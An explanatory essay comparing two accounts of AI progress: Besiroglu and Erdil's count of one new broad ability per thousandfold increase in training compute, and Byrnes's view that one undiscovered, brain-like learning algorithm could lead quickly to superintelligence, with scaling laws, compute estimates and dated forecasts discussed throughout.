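# Whether more training compute brings human-like AI abilities gradually or by breakthrough

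## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Over the past fifteen years, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have gained a series of broad abilities, while developers have enormously increased the computing power used to train them. The systems learned to beat the best human players at Go and other complex games, then to write fluent text, then to work through problems in mathematics and programming. Forecasters disagree about how the growth in computing power is connected to these abilities. Some think that each large increase in computing power lets researchers find roughly one more broad ability, so human-like AI will come piece by piece. Others think that one idea nobody has had yet will supply most of what is missing, and that it may need rather little computing power.

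### Training compute and experiment compute

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input (such as the beginning of a sentence) into an output (such as the next word). Training is the search for good values of those weights. The network produces outputs, and an algorithm measures their error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples.

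Training consists of arithmetic, and a model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into it. Researchers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that the largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP and that training compute for the models that use the most is growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), takes a little over four years.

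In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model works through a very large body of text and predicts the next piece at every point. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to mark them. Developers then refine the model in post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Until recently, most gains came from larger pretraining runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since the start of 2025, more of them have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

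Before the training run that produces a released model, researchers test methods on smaller models, generate training data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on what goes into AI, distinguishes the final run from these experimental or "derisking" runs. Researchers use a lot of compute to try things out, and this is called experiment compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending covers generating training data as well as experiments. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final runs' share of the actual computation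 is probably somewhat higher than their share of the spending.

The two kinds of compute can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind it, including experiments, was probably higher, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Someone who says that more compute brings new abilities may mean bigger final runs or more and bigger experiments, and the two claims need different evidence.

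### Loss, and the form of a scaling law

Researchers track pretraining by measuring how badly the model predicts text held back from its training data. This measure is called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by Gwern prompted by GPT-3, describes what a model learns as its loss falls. The loss is measured in bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the next character. A program that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common and how often spaces occur lowers it to about 5. Learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. People predicting the next character get to about 0.7. Most of the fall therefore comes early, from the most basic knowledge. A model that always matches "he" or "she" to the right name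 beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. That improvement would barely show on a graph of the loss, even though a reader would notice it at once.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. In its usual form,

L = E + A·C^(−a)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is never wholly predictable. A and a are constants that the researchers obtain from the fit. The second term, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can still eat into.

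If a = 0.05, multiplying the compute by a thousand multiplies the reducible loss by 1000^(−0.05), or about 0.71. If the floor and the reducible loss both start at 1.00, the total falls from 2.00 to 1.71. A second thousandfold increase brings it to 1.50 and a third to about 1.35. Each step takes a thousand times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less. Halving the reducible loss takes about a millionfold increase in compute.

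The numbers are realistic for language models. For GPT-3, Gwern used the formula 2.57 × C^(−0.048), which gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the compute (on a different scale from bits per character). The formula has no floor term, so its predicted loss keeps shrinking towards zero as compute grows, and it can only hold over a limited range. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) cites larger exponents, between 0.07 and 0.35, for early work on images, language and sound. At 0.35, a thousandfold increase in compute would remove more than 90% of the reducible loss.

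The formula has no term for abilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore distinguish a weak claim, that loss falls along such a curve as compute grows, from a strong one, that new abilities appear as the loss falls. An experiment could refute the weak claim by showing that the loss stops falling. They argue that nobody can refute the strong claim as it stands, because its proponents do not specify which ability will appear, or when. That seems right about the loose version of the claim, so a fair test needs a forecast that names the ability and gives at least a rough amount of compute in advance.

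### Three questions that people run together

"Gradual" can describe the scores, the methods behind the scores, or the way in which researchers came by the methods. That makes three questions.

1. Does performance on a task rise smoothly as compute grows?
2. Do the methods arrive in many small steps or in a few large ones?
3. Does more compute cause researchers to find the methods, or does it only make known methods pay?

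The answers can differ. Suppose a laboratory makes one discovery in its first year and spends the next ten years only training larger models with it. Its test scores climb smoothly. Someone who looks only at the scores will call this gradual progress, but the only advance in method came in the first year, before the laboratory had used most of its compute.

Suppose a firm's translation software makes the same twenty kinds of mistake in every document. Engineers eliminate one kind a month, and the firm counts the documents that need no correction. The count stays at zero for nineteen months and then jumps to include every document in the twentieth, even though the software improved gradually throughout.

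The question about causes is harder to answer from a graph of ability against compute. A method that first succeeds in 2020, on a very large computer, could have either of two histories. In one, a student published the method in 1995, but it went unused because computers were too slow. In the other, the method did worse than its rivals in every small experiment and overtook them only in runs that cost a million dollars, so nobody could have identified it as the better method before such runs became affordable. The graph would look identical in both cases, so only the record of who tried what, when, and on how large a computer can distinguish them.

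Research contains both patterns. Compute helped make a known method work in the case of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that its basic algorithms existed in the 1980s and became effective in the 2010s, once researchers had large datasets and graphics chips. Gwern, by contrast, described the laboratory DeepMind as valuing compute because it gave researchers a better tool "to hunt for the right algorithms", which they would still have to find piece by piece.

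Some methods fall between these cases. They are simple enough that someone could have written them down years earlier, but nobody had a reason to look for them until bigger machines made them useful. They still tend to appear when compute grows, but finding them doesn't depend on experiments run with the extra compute, so a group with few chips might well be the one to discover them.

### The two accounts and what would favour each

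Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on AI forecasting at Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, described the stepwise account in an April 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. They use "unlocks" to mean the points at which a broad ability such as language or reasoning first becomes available, and Besiroglu estimated about one unlock per thousandfold increase in training compute. In their account, more chips let researchers run more experiments at larger scales, and several abilities, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, have yet to be unlocked this way.

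On the single-algorithm account, today's language models lack a fairly simple and far more efficient learning algorithm, and the human brain shows that such an algorithm can exist. Somebody will eventually find it. After that, getting from the first impressive results to abilities beyond the human level would take little further research and little compute.

The size of individual algorithmic improvements, and the role of compute in finding them, are better evidence than smooth curves of whether human-like abilities will come gradually or by breakthrough. Smooth curves are consistent with both views, because someone who expects a breakthrough from an undiscovered algorithm can accept that language models improve steadily and still argue that the new algorithm would follow a different curve.

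A past advance supports the stepwise account if it consists of several separable methods, each of them modest, and if the experiments that identified those methods needed more compute than anyone had a few years earlier. The support is stronger if small experiments would have given the wrong answer. An advance supports the single-algorithm account if one idea brought most of the improvement at equal compute, if its inventors found it on cheap hardware, and if it would have worked years earlier on the machines available then. The last two conditions matter most, because a large step that only a giant cluster of chips could reveal would be a breakthrough, but not the kind that arrives with little compute.

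Some advances may support neither. Gwern also describes a strong scaling hypothesis, in which simple networks of a known design develop ever more sophisticated behaviour just by being made larger. If an ability appears in a larger model with no new method, the added compute produced it and no discovery was needed.

Evidence about causes will stay weaker than evidence about the rest of the question. Besiroglu noted in the interview that important innovations tend to come from laboratories with many chips. But those laboratories also have more money and talented people, and Patel objected that compute and progress could rise together without one causing the other. The clean test would be to watch the whole industry work with, say, a thirtieth of its compute. Erdil conceded that nobody has run this test, and Besiroglu called the available data quite poor. A small laboratory beating a larger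 one does not settle the matter either, because in Erdil's view compute and good research judgement each limit what the other can achieve, so a laboratory with many chips can still waste them.

History can test the single-algorithm account only indirectly, because knowing how often one simple idea has changed everything would not rule out another that is still undiscovered.

The stepwise account predicts a rate at which new broad abilities appear, which the loose claim about scaling does not, though what counts as one broad ability is partly a matter of taste. But Besiroglu said he would doubt that many unlocks remain if a model could handle long tasks across many settings, for example by playing through an arbitrary computer game released after its training data ended.

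### Why forecasts depend on the answer

If compute leads researchers to new methods, its growth gives a rough idea of when new abilities will arrive. If compute grew fivefold a year and each thousandfold increase unlocked one broad ability, a new one would arrive about every four years, and less often once money, chips or electricity ran short. Outsiders could make such estimates too. Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centres as an early sign of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing. Spending is still increasing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

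If human-like AI depends mostly on one missing idea, growth in computing power would not predict when that idea will arrive. Cheaper chips would make the idea easier to test, and many would already be available when someone found it. Going from the first hint of the idea to systems beyond human ability might take two years or less. A small group could do it without building anything visible in satellite photographs.

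The role of compute also affects how much AI systems that do research could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. A large number of automated researchers could speed it up a lot if new methods come from thinking, but the supply of chips would soon limit them if those methods come from large experiments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that particular abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. A forecaster could then correctly predict that a new ability would appear at a certain level of compute without knowing which ability it would be.

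## The case for one new ability per thousandfold increase in compute

In their April 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu and Erdil offered a forecast of roughly this kind for when AI could do every job that a person can do remotely. Erdil said this might happen around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner.

No existing trend leads directly to a date for full automation. AI has automated so little of the economy that extrapolating from its share so far would put full automation centuries away, which Erdil doesn't believe. So the two of them counted abilities instead.

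### The count

Besiroglu starts with AlexNet, the 2012 neural network whose success at recognising objects in photographs set off the deep learning boom. Between AlexNet and the largest models of early 2025, training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude. The unlocks he names in that period are playing complex games such as Go and the team video game Dota, then language, then abstract reasoning together with coding and perhaps mathematics. Three unlocks in nine orders of magnitude give his rate of one per thousandfold increase.

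Besiroglu also put the rate at about one unlock every three years. That fits the "past 10 years" he was describing better than the thirteen years since AlexNet. Three unlocks in thirteen years is about one every four years.

He then listed what might still be missing: coherence over very long tasks, agency (acting on one's own to pursue a goal), and an understanding of images, sound and video as full as a person's. If each requires another thousandfold increase in compute, as the earlier abilities did, all three together would require a billionfold increase.

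Besiroglu thought that only three or four orders of magnitude of growth in compute were left before data centres, power stations and chip factories would take up a sizeable share of world output. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* agrees. It found that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 2,000 times (3.3 orders of magnitude) more than 10²⁶ FLOP, would probably be possible by 2030. Electric power would run short first, followed by the capacity to make chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, also found continued growth feasible, though a change in investors' mood, tight regulation or a shortage of chips or energy could interrupt it.

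By these estimates, scaling compute at the recent pace would bring one more ability. The other two would come later, when compute is growing much more slowly.

### What the count implies for dates

Turning the count into dates requires assumptions about how fast training compute grows. Suppose that from April 2025 it grows fourfold a year, the pace Epoch AI reported in 2024, until it has risen by 3.5 orders of magnitude in early 2031, and that it then doubles every two years. The slower rate is only an illustration of what cheaper chips and a growing economy might allow. A thousandfold increase takes five years at the faster rate and twenty at the slower one.

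| Abilities still missing | Orders of magnitude needed | Last one arrives, if fourfold growth never slows | Last one arrives, if growth slows in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Three, each at half the past cost | 4.5 | 2032 | 2037 |
| Two | 6 | 2035 | 2047 |
| Three, one of them at half cost | 7.5 | 2037 | 2057 |
| Three | 9 | 2040 | 2067 |
| Four | 12 | 2045 | 2087 |

If three abilities are missing and the slowdown comes in 2031, taking the count literally gives a date more than twenty years later than Erdil's. Part of the difference probably comes from Erdil's expectation that AI will speed up economic growth once it has automated much of the economy. A faster-growing economy could pay for more chips, which would shorten the slow period.

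The forecast is very sensitive to small changes in how many abilities are missing and how much compute each one needs. In the last column, full automation comes ten years sooner if one of the three abilities needs half as many orders of magnitude of compute as expected, and twenty years sooner if only two abilities are missing.

The forecast also depends on how finely one divides past progress. Someone who counts reasoning, coding and mathematics separately gets five past abilities, one per 1.8 orders of magnitude of compute. At that rate, three more would arrive by 2043 even with the slowdown. But someone who divides past abilities more finely should divide future ones the same way. If the three missing abilities also become five, they again require nine orders of magnitude in total. The result therefore depends on the ratio of missing abilities to past ones, which nobody has an independent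 way to measure.

Even with an agreed list, three unlocks are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If unlocks arrived at random, at a constant average rate per order of magnitude of compute, three in nine orders would be compatible at the 95% level with anything from about one per order to one per fourteen. There is also little reason to think that all abilities require the same increase in compute. Erdil and Barnett discussed chess, where going from a middling club player to a world champion took about five orders of magnitude of extra compute and better software combined. That improvement within one game took more than the three orders proposed for a whole new ability.

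The fast period could also be slower than the table assumes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* explains that developers have been lengthening training runs as well as using more computing power for them, and that runs of more than a year are unlikely. The computing power behind the largest runs was growing only about 2.4-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page put the past year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. At either rate, a thousandfold increase takes between seven and eight years instead of five.

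### How compute is supposed to produce an ability

Besiroglu argues that a thousandfold increase in compute should bring a new ability because an ability depends on many other pieces of technology, which developers produce while solving the problems that come up at each larger scale.

He asked what it would have taken to build a reasoning model in 2015. Developers would have needed to train a model on tens of thousands of graphics chips, and each tenfold increase on the way there would have posed unsolved problems. They would have needed tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to give the model knowledge that later training could draw on. They would also have had to make the trained model much cheaper to run, for instance by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce enormous numbers of long attempts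 at problems, which takes a long time if the model is slow. A reasoning model that writes only a couple of tokens a second would also make a poor product.

So the method that finally brings an ability may look simple, or even be simple, although most of the work went into making it usable. On this account, agency could one day look just as easy to produce, once somebody finds a short recipe that works on the models of that time but would have failed on earlier ones.

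Erdil went further, telling Patel that a researcher ten or fifteen years ago probably couldn't even have conceived of the innovations that matter today, because they were too far from the conditions in which those innovations make sense. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) adds that most important software innovations appear to require experiment compute to find and to work only at large scales. If so, a brilliant group with few chips would mostly be searching at scales where these innovations don't work. The essay contains no examples, so the claim depends on evidence of how much compute particular discoveries took.

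Besiroglu's own evidence is indirect. He said that traditional software has improved by about 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware. He added that AI algorithms improved at a similar pace until deep learning, when progress in both compute and algorithms accelerated. He also pointed out that several major innovations were ways to use compute better. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, let developers use more chips in parallel. FlashAttention runs one of the Transformer's central operations faster, and developers use the Chinchilla scaling law to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more data.

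These examples support the idea that growing compute gives people a reason to look for certain methods. They are weaker evidence that finding them took a lot of compute. A researcher could use pencil, paper and a single chip to work out a more efficient way to run an operation. Chinchilla is better evidence for Besiroglu's claim, because finding a scaling law requires fitting it to the results of many training runs.

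Patel raised a survey in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute. They said about a third as much as usual. If progress follows a power law in compute, cutting compute tenfold would roughly halve progress, so compute matters a good deal, but thinking can make up for much of a shortage. Erdil replied that researchers answering this question imagine losing only their own compute, so they would still benefit from what others discovered with theirs.

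Besiroglu measures new abilities against training compute, but the mechanism behind them depends largely on compute used for experiments. The two kinds of compute grew together for most of the period he describes, so we can't tell from that period which one new abilities depended on. They have since diverged at times, as with GPT-5. If new abilities depend on experiments, the size of the largest training run is becoming a worse guide to when they will appear.

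### Whether the remaining steps are small

Patel thought that the two forecasters were overstating the remaining work. He drew on "unhobbling", a term from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. On this view, today's models already have much of the intelligence they need, but developers are limiting how well they can use it. A model gets a few minutes' worth of background on a job that a person would learn over months. It has trained mostly on text, with little experience of ordinary office software. Until recently, it also had to answer without reasoning through the problem first. Removing these handicaps ought to be easier than creating a new form of intelligence.

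The history of chatbots and reasoning models seemed to support this. Patel said that turning a pretrained model into one that could hold a conversation took about 1% more compute, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning had so far also taken a small share of the total. Training a model to use a computer for days at a time would perhaps take another 1%.

Besiroglu answered that reasoning seems to take little compute only to someone who already has everything it requires. The percentage covers the last step and leaves out the pretraining that it depends on. Even 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. He added that people could have talked the same way about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess from scratch by playing against itself. They could have called it a small general intelligence that only needed some text and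 context. Adding those wouldn't have worked, because developers had to rethink how they trained models.

Patel replied that in 2015 there was nothing to build reasoning on, whereas by 2025 there were pretrained models and several known ways of training them further. Erdil asked why anyone should assume that language models are the big missing piece, since AlphaZero had looked just as impressive and then did poorly when people tried to apply it to mathematics.

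Patel's point seems stronger here. AlphaZero knew only the board games it played, while a language model has read about almost every kind of work people do. But a model can read about a task and still do it badly. In early 2025, Anthropic's model Claude had seen plenty of guides to the video game *Pokémon Red* and could explain how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, but when it played, it got stuck there for about two days. Patel said the model only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, and Erdil asked whether that was easy.

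Both sides can accept that a final step using little compute produced reasoning on top of a base that took much more. They disagree about whether the base that existed in 2025 was already good enough for agency, and the 1% figure can't settle that.

### Whether agency falls next

A few weeks before the Patel interview, Erdil discussed the same count with Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch AI who expected faster progress. They agreed on most of the facts. Barnett said that game playing had "fallen" to AI in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If three or four such domains remained, AI might be able to do everything in ten to fifteen years.

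Erdil pointed out that those three domains had taken nine orders of magnitude of compute, and Barnett conceded that another nine would be a very long way from the current level. But Barnett thought AI could change the economy before it had every missing ability. Agency alone, or just the ability to keep track of a job over weeks, would be worth a great deal, since most jobs depend on accumulated background. Erdil agreed that this could bring in trillions of dollars a year but didn't think it would be enough for explosive growth.

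They differed more over what would come next. Erdil expected models to gain one more ability comparable to mathematics by 2030, and guessed that it would be something other than agency, perhaps long context or a real understanding of images and video. Within five years, models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in competitions, and he saw much slower progress in planning and carrying out tasks.

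He expected the difference because of Moravec's paradox. Evolution has been improving the skills that all people share, such as handling objects or adjusting a plan when something goes wrong, for a very long time. It has done little to improve our chess or algebra, so people differ widely at them and machines overtake us fairly easily. An ability that almost everyone has is therefore likely to be hard for AI.

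Erdil also thought that agency and long context were separate problems, because models made strange mistakes in short tasks too. He described a test by Colin Fraser, who writes about the limitations of language models. Fraser gave a model a directory of numbered files, one of which held a password, and charged it a dollar for each command. The model learned that if it opened an empty file, all lower-numbered files were empty too, so the password had to be in the last file. Even reasoning models opened files at random until they found it. In another version, the password was worth three dollars and could be in any of ten files. The sensible choice was not to play, but the models usually played and lost money.

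Barnett expected models to solve this whole class of problem within a few years, because they kept passing tests that people had said they couldn't pass. Erdil concluded from the same record that the common-sense puzzles critics had once set had not been the obstacle, since models got better at them and the economy didn't transform. In Erdil's view, each advance reveals an ability that nobody had thought to list, and a person in 2010 could also have said that only one or two things were left to work out.

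This is a good objection to any short list of missing abilities, including Besiroglu's, though it doesn't prove that the list will keep growing. If the list does grow as researchers learn more, each earlier count was too low, and forecasts based on it will give dates that are too early.

Erdil and Barnett came closest to agreeing when they discussed how to produce agency. Erdil gave more than an 80% chance that a trillion tokens of models making and carrying out plans could easily be enough to turn existing models into capable agents, but nobody had such data or knew what it would cost to generate. Barnett suggested recording people at work, training a model on the recordings until it succeeded some of the time, and then using reinforcement learning to build on the successes. Erdil called this probably the most promising way he could see. Whether it works cheaply depends on how far skill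 learned on some tasks carries over to others, and Barnett was more hopeful about this than Erdil. Here they disagreed more about data than about how many orders of magnitude of compute agency would take.

### Erdil's forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Erdil's essay of 26 April 2025 sets out a fuller case for a median of about twenty years until AI can do all remote work, based on revenue rather than the count of unlocks. He estimates that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year in wages, and asks when AI revenue would reach that level, using the chip company Nvidia's sales as a proxy. If exponential growth continued, this would take seven or eight years. But fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

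He therefore prefers a curve on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, seven doublings take about 26 years on this curve, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate.

The essay also estimates the compute needed to run AI workers, as opposed to training them. Erdil assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and expects AI to be no more efficient than that at first. In twenty years, if chips keep improving at their present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, data centres could perform about 10²⁶ operations a second, roughly ten times the total for all human brains. Both estimates point to a similar period, but each is weakened by its reliance on a judgement, the first about the 30% slowdown and the second about spending.

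Erdil allowed that he could be wrong, and gave about a 30% chance to full automation of remote work within ten years. He also gave about a 10% chance to a "software-only singularity", in which automated researchers make algorithmic progress ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He thought this singularity unlikely because the need for experiments and data would slow the automated researchers.

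Events in 2026 cast doubt on the expected slowdown. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reported that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%. No company can keep that up for long, and it is weak evidence about the next twenty years, but growth was not levelling off. According to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, every forecaster in its comparison who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer. Patel also moved his forecast closer in November, when he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because he had come to expect AI to automate AI research.

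Erdil's views shifted less. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, is a discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who was by then a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil's median for full automation was now 2040, five years earlier than in the 2025 interview. Patel summarised Erdil's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, defined as one that yields AI more competent than any human expert, as around 20%. Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo's estimate was more than 50%. The definition differs slightly from the one in the 2025 essay, but Erdil was now giving a similar event at least as high a probability in less than a third of the time. He still based his doubts on the fixed supply of chips and data.

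Erdil also told Patel that he expected AI systems to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, in 2027. This is close to the test Besiroglu named in 2025 as a reason to doubt that many unlocks remained. Erdil's median for full automation is thirteen years later, so he evidently expects even a system that passes such a test to lack a good deal.

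## The case for a single undiscovered learning algorithm

The view that one discovery could supply most of human-like intelligence grew out of two debates. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts. Hanson expected gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention builds on the last, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated a similar question. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly intelligent one, and would already change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner can have most of the parts and almost none of the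 effect. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, by Yudkowsky's reckoning, and nowhere near a tenth of our effect on the world. Evolution can't have added many genes to get from an ape's brain to ours, so Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in design can open up many abilities at once.

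Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, developed this idea into a forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack and that no amount of further training will give them. He argues that developers have been making up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering. Eight billion people have roughly the same kind of brain, and a person who wants to learn industrial design can just learn it. An AI with the missing core would do the same, without a research project to prepare it for the job.

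Byrnes expects this AI to reach superintelligence, meaning it would figure things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He differs from Yudkowsky in thinking it could get there without improving itself. His forecast depends on the brain containing an algorithm that nobody has found, and on the separate assumptions that this algorithm is simple, needs little compute to run and can be perfected quickly.

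### The evidence from the brain

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts in a random state and then learns vision, language, movement and reasoning. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, somebody could program it and get a machine that does what a cortex does. Nobody has done this, so Byrnes infers that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

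Nobody knows how the cortex works, so we can't tell how much of its method AI researchers have already found. A commenter on Byrnes's post cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter adds that several alternatives to the Transformer now match it without doing much better, and infers that most of the gains come from scale. Another possible explanation is that all these designs share a limitation that the brain doesn't have.

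Byrnes infers that the algorithm is simple from the limited size of the genome, which has to contain the instructions for building a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds roughly 750 megabytes. Only part of this concerns the brain, but even 1% of it could hold as much text as a dozen novels. The genome's size therefore limits the algorithm's complexity but still leaves room for many separate tricks.

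Another commenter supposed, for the sake of argument, that the brain depends on twenty innovations, each hard to work out. Evolution works by small changes that have to be useful when they appear, so a brain with only some of the twenty must have worked to some extent. AI researchers might then find a few, build something moderately intelligent, and need a long time to find the others. A third commenter replied that engineers developed modern steam engines from cruder ones that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

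The steam engine shows that researchers who copy the brain needn't repeat evolution's gradual path. If they instead find the algorithm by trying out ideas in machine learning, they will probably keep whatever improves their results, which is a more gradual process.

Byrnes adds that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. One small change in the algorithm could explain the difference in ability. But a human brain is also about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the difference could equally come from enlarging an existing design.

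Even a simple algorithm can take a long time to find and get working. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this point in a comment on Byrnes's post. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing these models took many years of research.

### How much compute the algorithm would need

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to reach human level from scratch with a thousandth of that or less. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough, though he thinks researchers would more likely use about ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and finish in a couple of weeks.

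The second set-up fits his total. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them running at full speed would perform 2 × 10²² operations in 23 days. A gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than six years. Byrnes suggests "many months" for a single card, which would require the algorithm to use several times fewer operations.

*Foom & Doom 1* does not defend the compute estimate, which comes from Byrnes's views about which computations the brain performs. His upper limit of 2 × 10²² operations, spread over thirty years of life, is about 2 × 10¹³ a second. Erdil's figure for the brain is 10¹⁵ a second, about fifty times higher. Greenblatt puts the total for a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is fifteen times Byrnes's limit and about the same as GPT-3's training run.

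If Greenblatt's figure is right, OpenAI had used a human lifetime's worth of compute to train one model by 2020, and that model was far less capable than an adult. This is some evidence that the learning algorithm matters more than the amount of compute. However, evolution refined the design of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps the human total should include that refinement. Greenblatt gives this possibility some weight, but not much, because evolution is an inefficient way to search.

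Byrnes also argues that a new method needn't follow known scaling curves, since LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, scale differently from Transformers. That is a good reason not to assume today's compute requirements will last, but it doesn't give us reason to expect them to fall a thousandfold.

Greenblatt thinks cheap compute may lead to the discovery. Another commenter asked why anyone should expect a new paradigm within ten years if language models stall, when neuroscience, an old field, hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Greenblatt answered that training runs on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become affordable. One costs about $200,000 and should cost around $30,000 in five years, so researchers can now run many experiments at that scale and some at much larger ones. He put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at around 20% if progress with language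 models stalled.

On this view, one idea could still bring most of the improvement, but the growth of compute would help determine when somebody found it. Byrnes's own estimate makes compute much less important. At Greenblatt's prices, 2 × 10²² FLOP costs about $13,000, and training GPT-3 in 2020 took enough compute for fifteen such runs. If Byrnes is right, a shortage of chips can't explain why nobody has found the algorithm, and the idea itself must be very hard to find.

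### From an unimpressive system to superintelligence

Byrnes expects the new approach to look irrelevant for years, as a niche subject that produces toy demonstrations. Once it does something plainly impressive that language models can't, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. A single training run might even be enough. By Byrnes's account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models develop into superintelligence, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

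He expects such a short gap because an AI that works things out for itself would have to solve nearly all the hard problems before it could do useful intellectual work, leaving few to solve afterward. Language models, by contrast, get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but does little to help them go beyond what people know.

Byrnes draws a comparison with AlphaZero, which started from random moves. Getting it to the level of a skilled player was difficult, but making it superhuman then took little extra research. Developers could also give a human-level AI more artificial neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn. He can't think of any obstacle that would hold an AI at an impressive level for hundreds of person-years but wouldn't have stopped it from reaching that level.

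Greenblatt suggested that this obstacle could be efficiency. The first working version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at particular tasks. Making it as efficient as the brain would take years of further research. In that case, someone would use a very large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

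Greenblatt also reads the history of Go differently. Programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and the original AlphaGo started by imitating human games. In AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them, each tenfold increase in compute raised skill by perhaps two to four human standard deviations. At that rate, going from a good player (two standard deviations above the median) to one far beyond the champion (7.5 above) would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans, so the same improvement would take almost 40,000 times as much. More compute doesn't necessarily require more research, so these figures don't rule out Byrnes's 30 person-years, but they make it much less likely that a small group could finish the work on a few chips.

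The two also disagree about whether researchers could combine the new method with existing ones. Greenblatt expects them to add imitation, or to build on language models, because this would give them useful results sooner. Early versions would then appear as improvements to existing AI, making the transition smoother. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a module that made her repeat his words in similar situations would make it harder for her to learn. Greenblatt answers that people learn a great deal from one another, and that language models apply what they learn by imitation to new situations.

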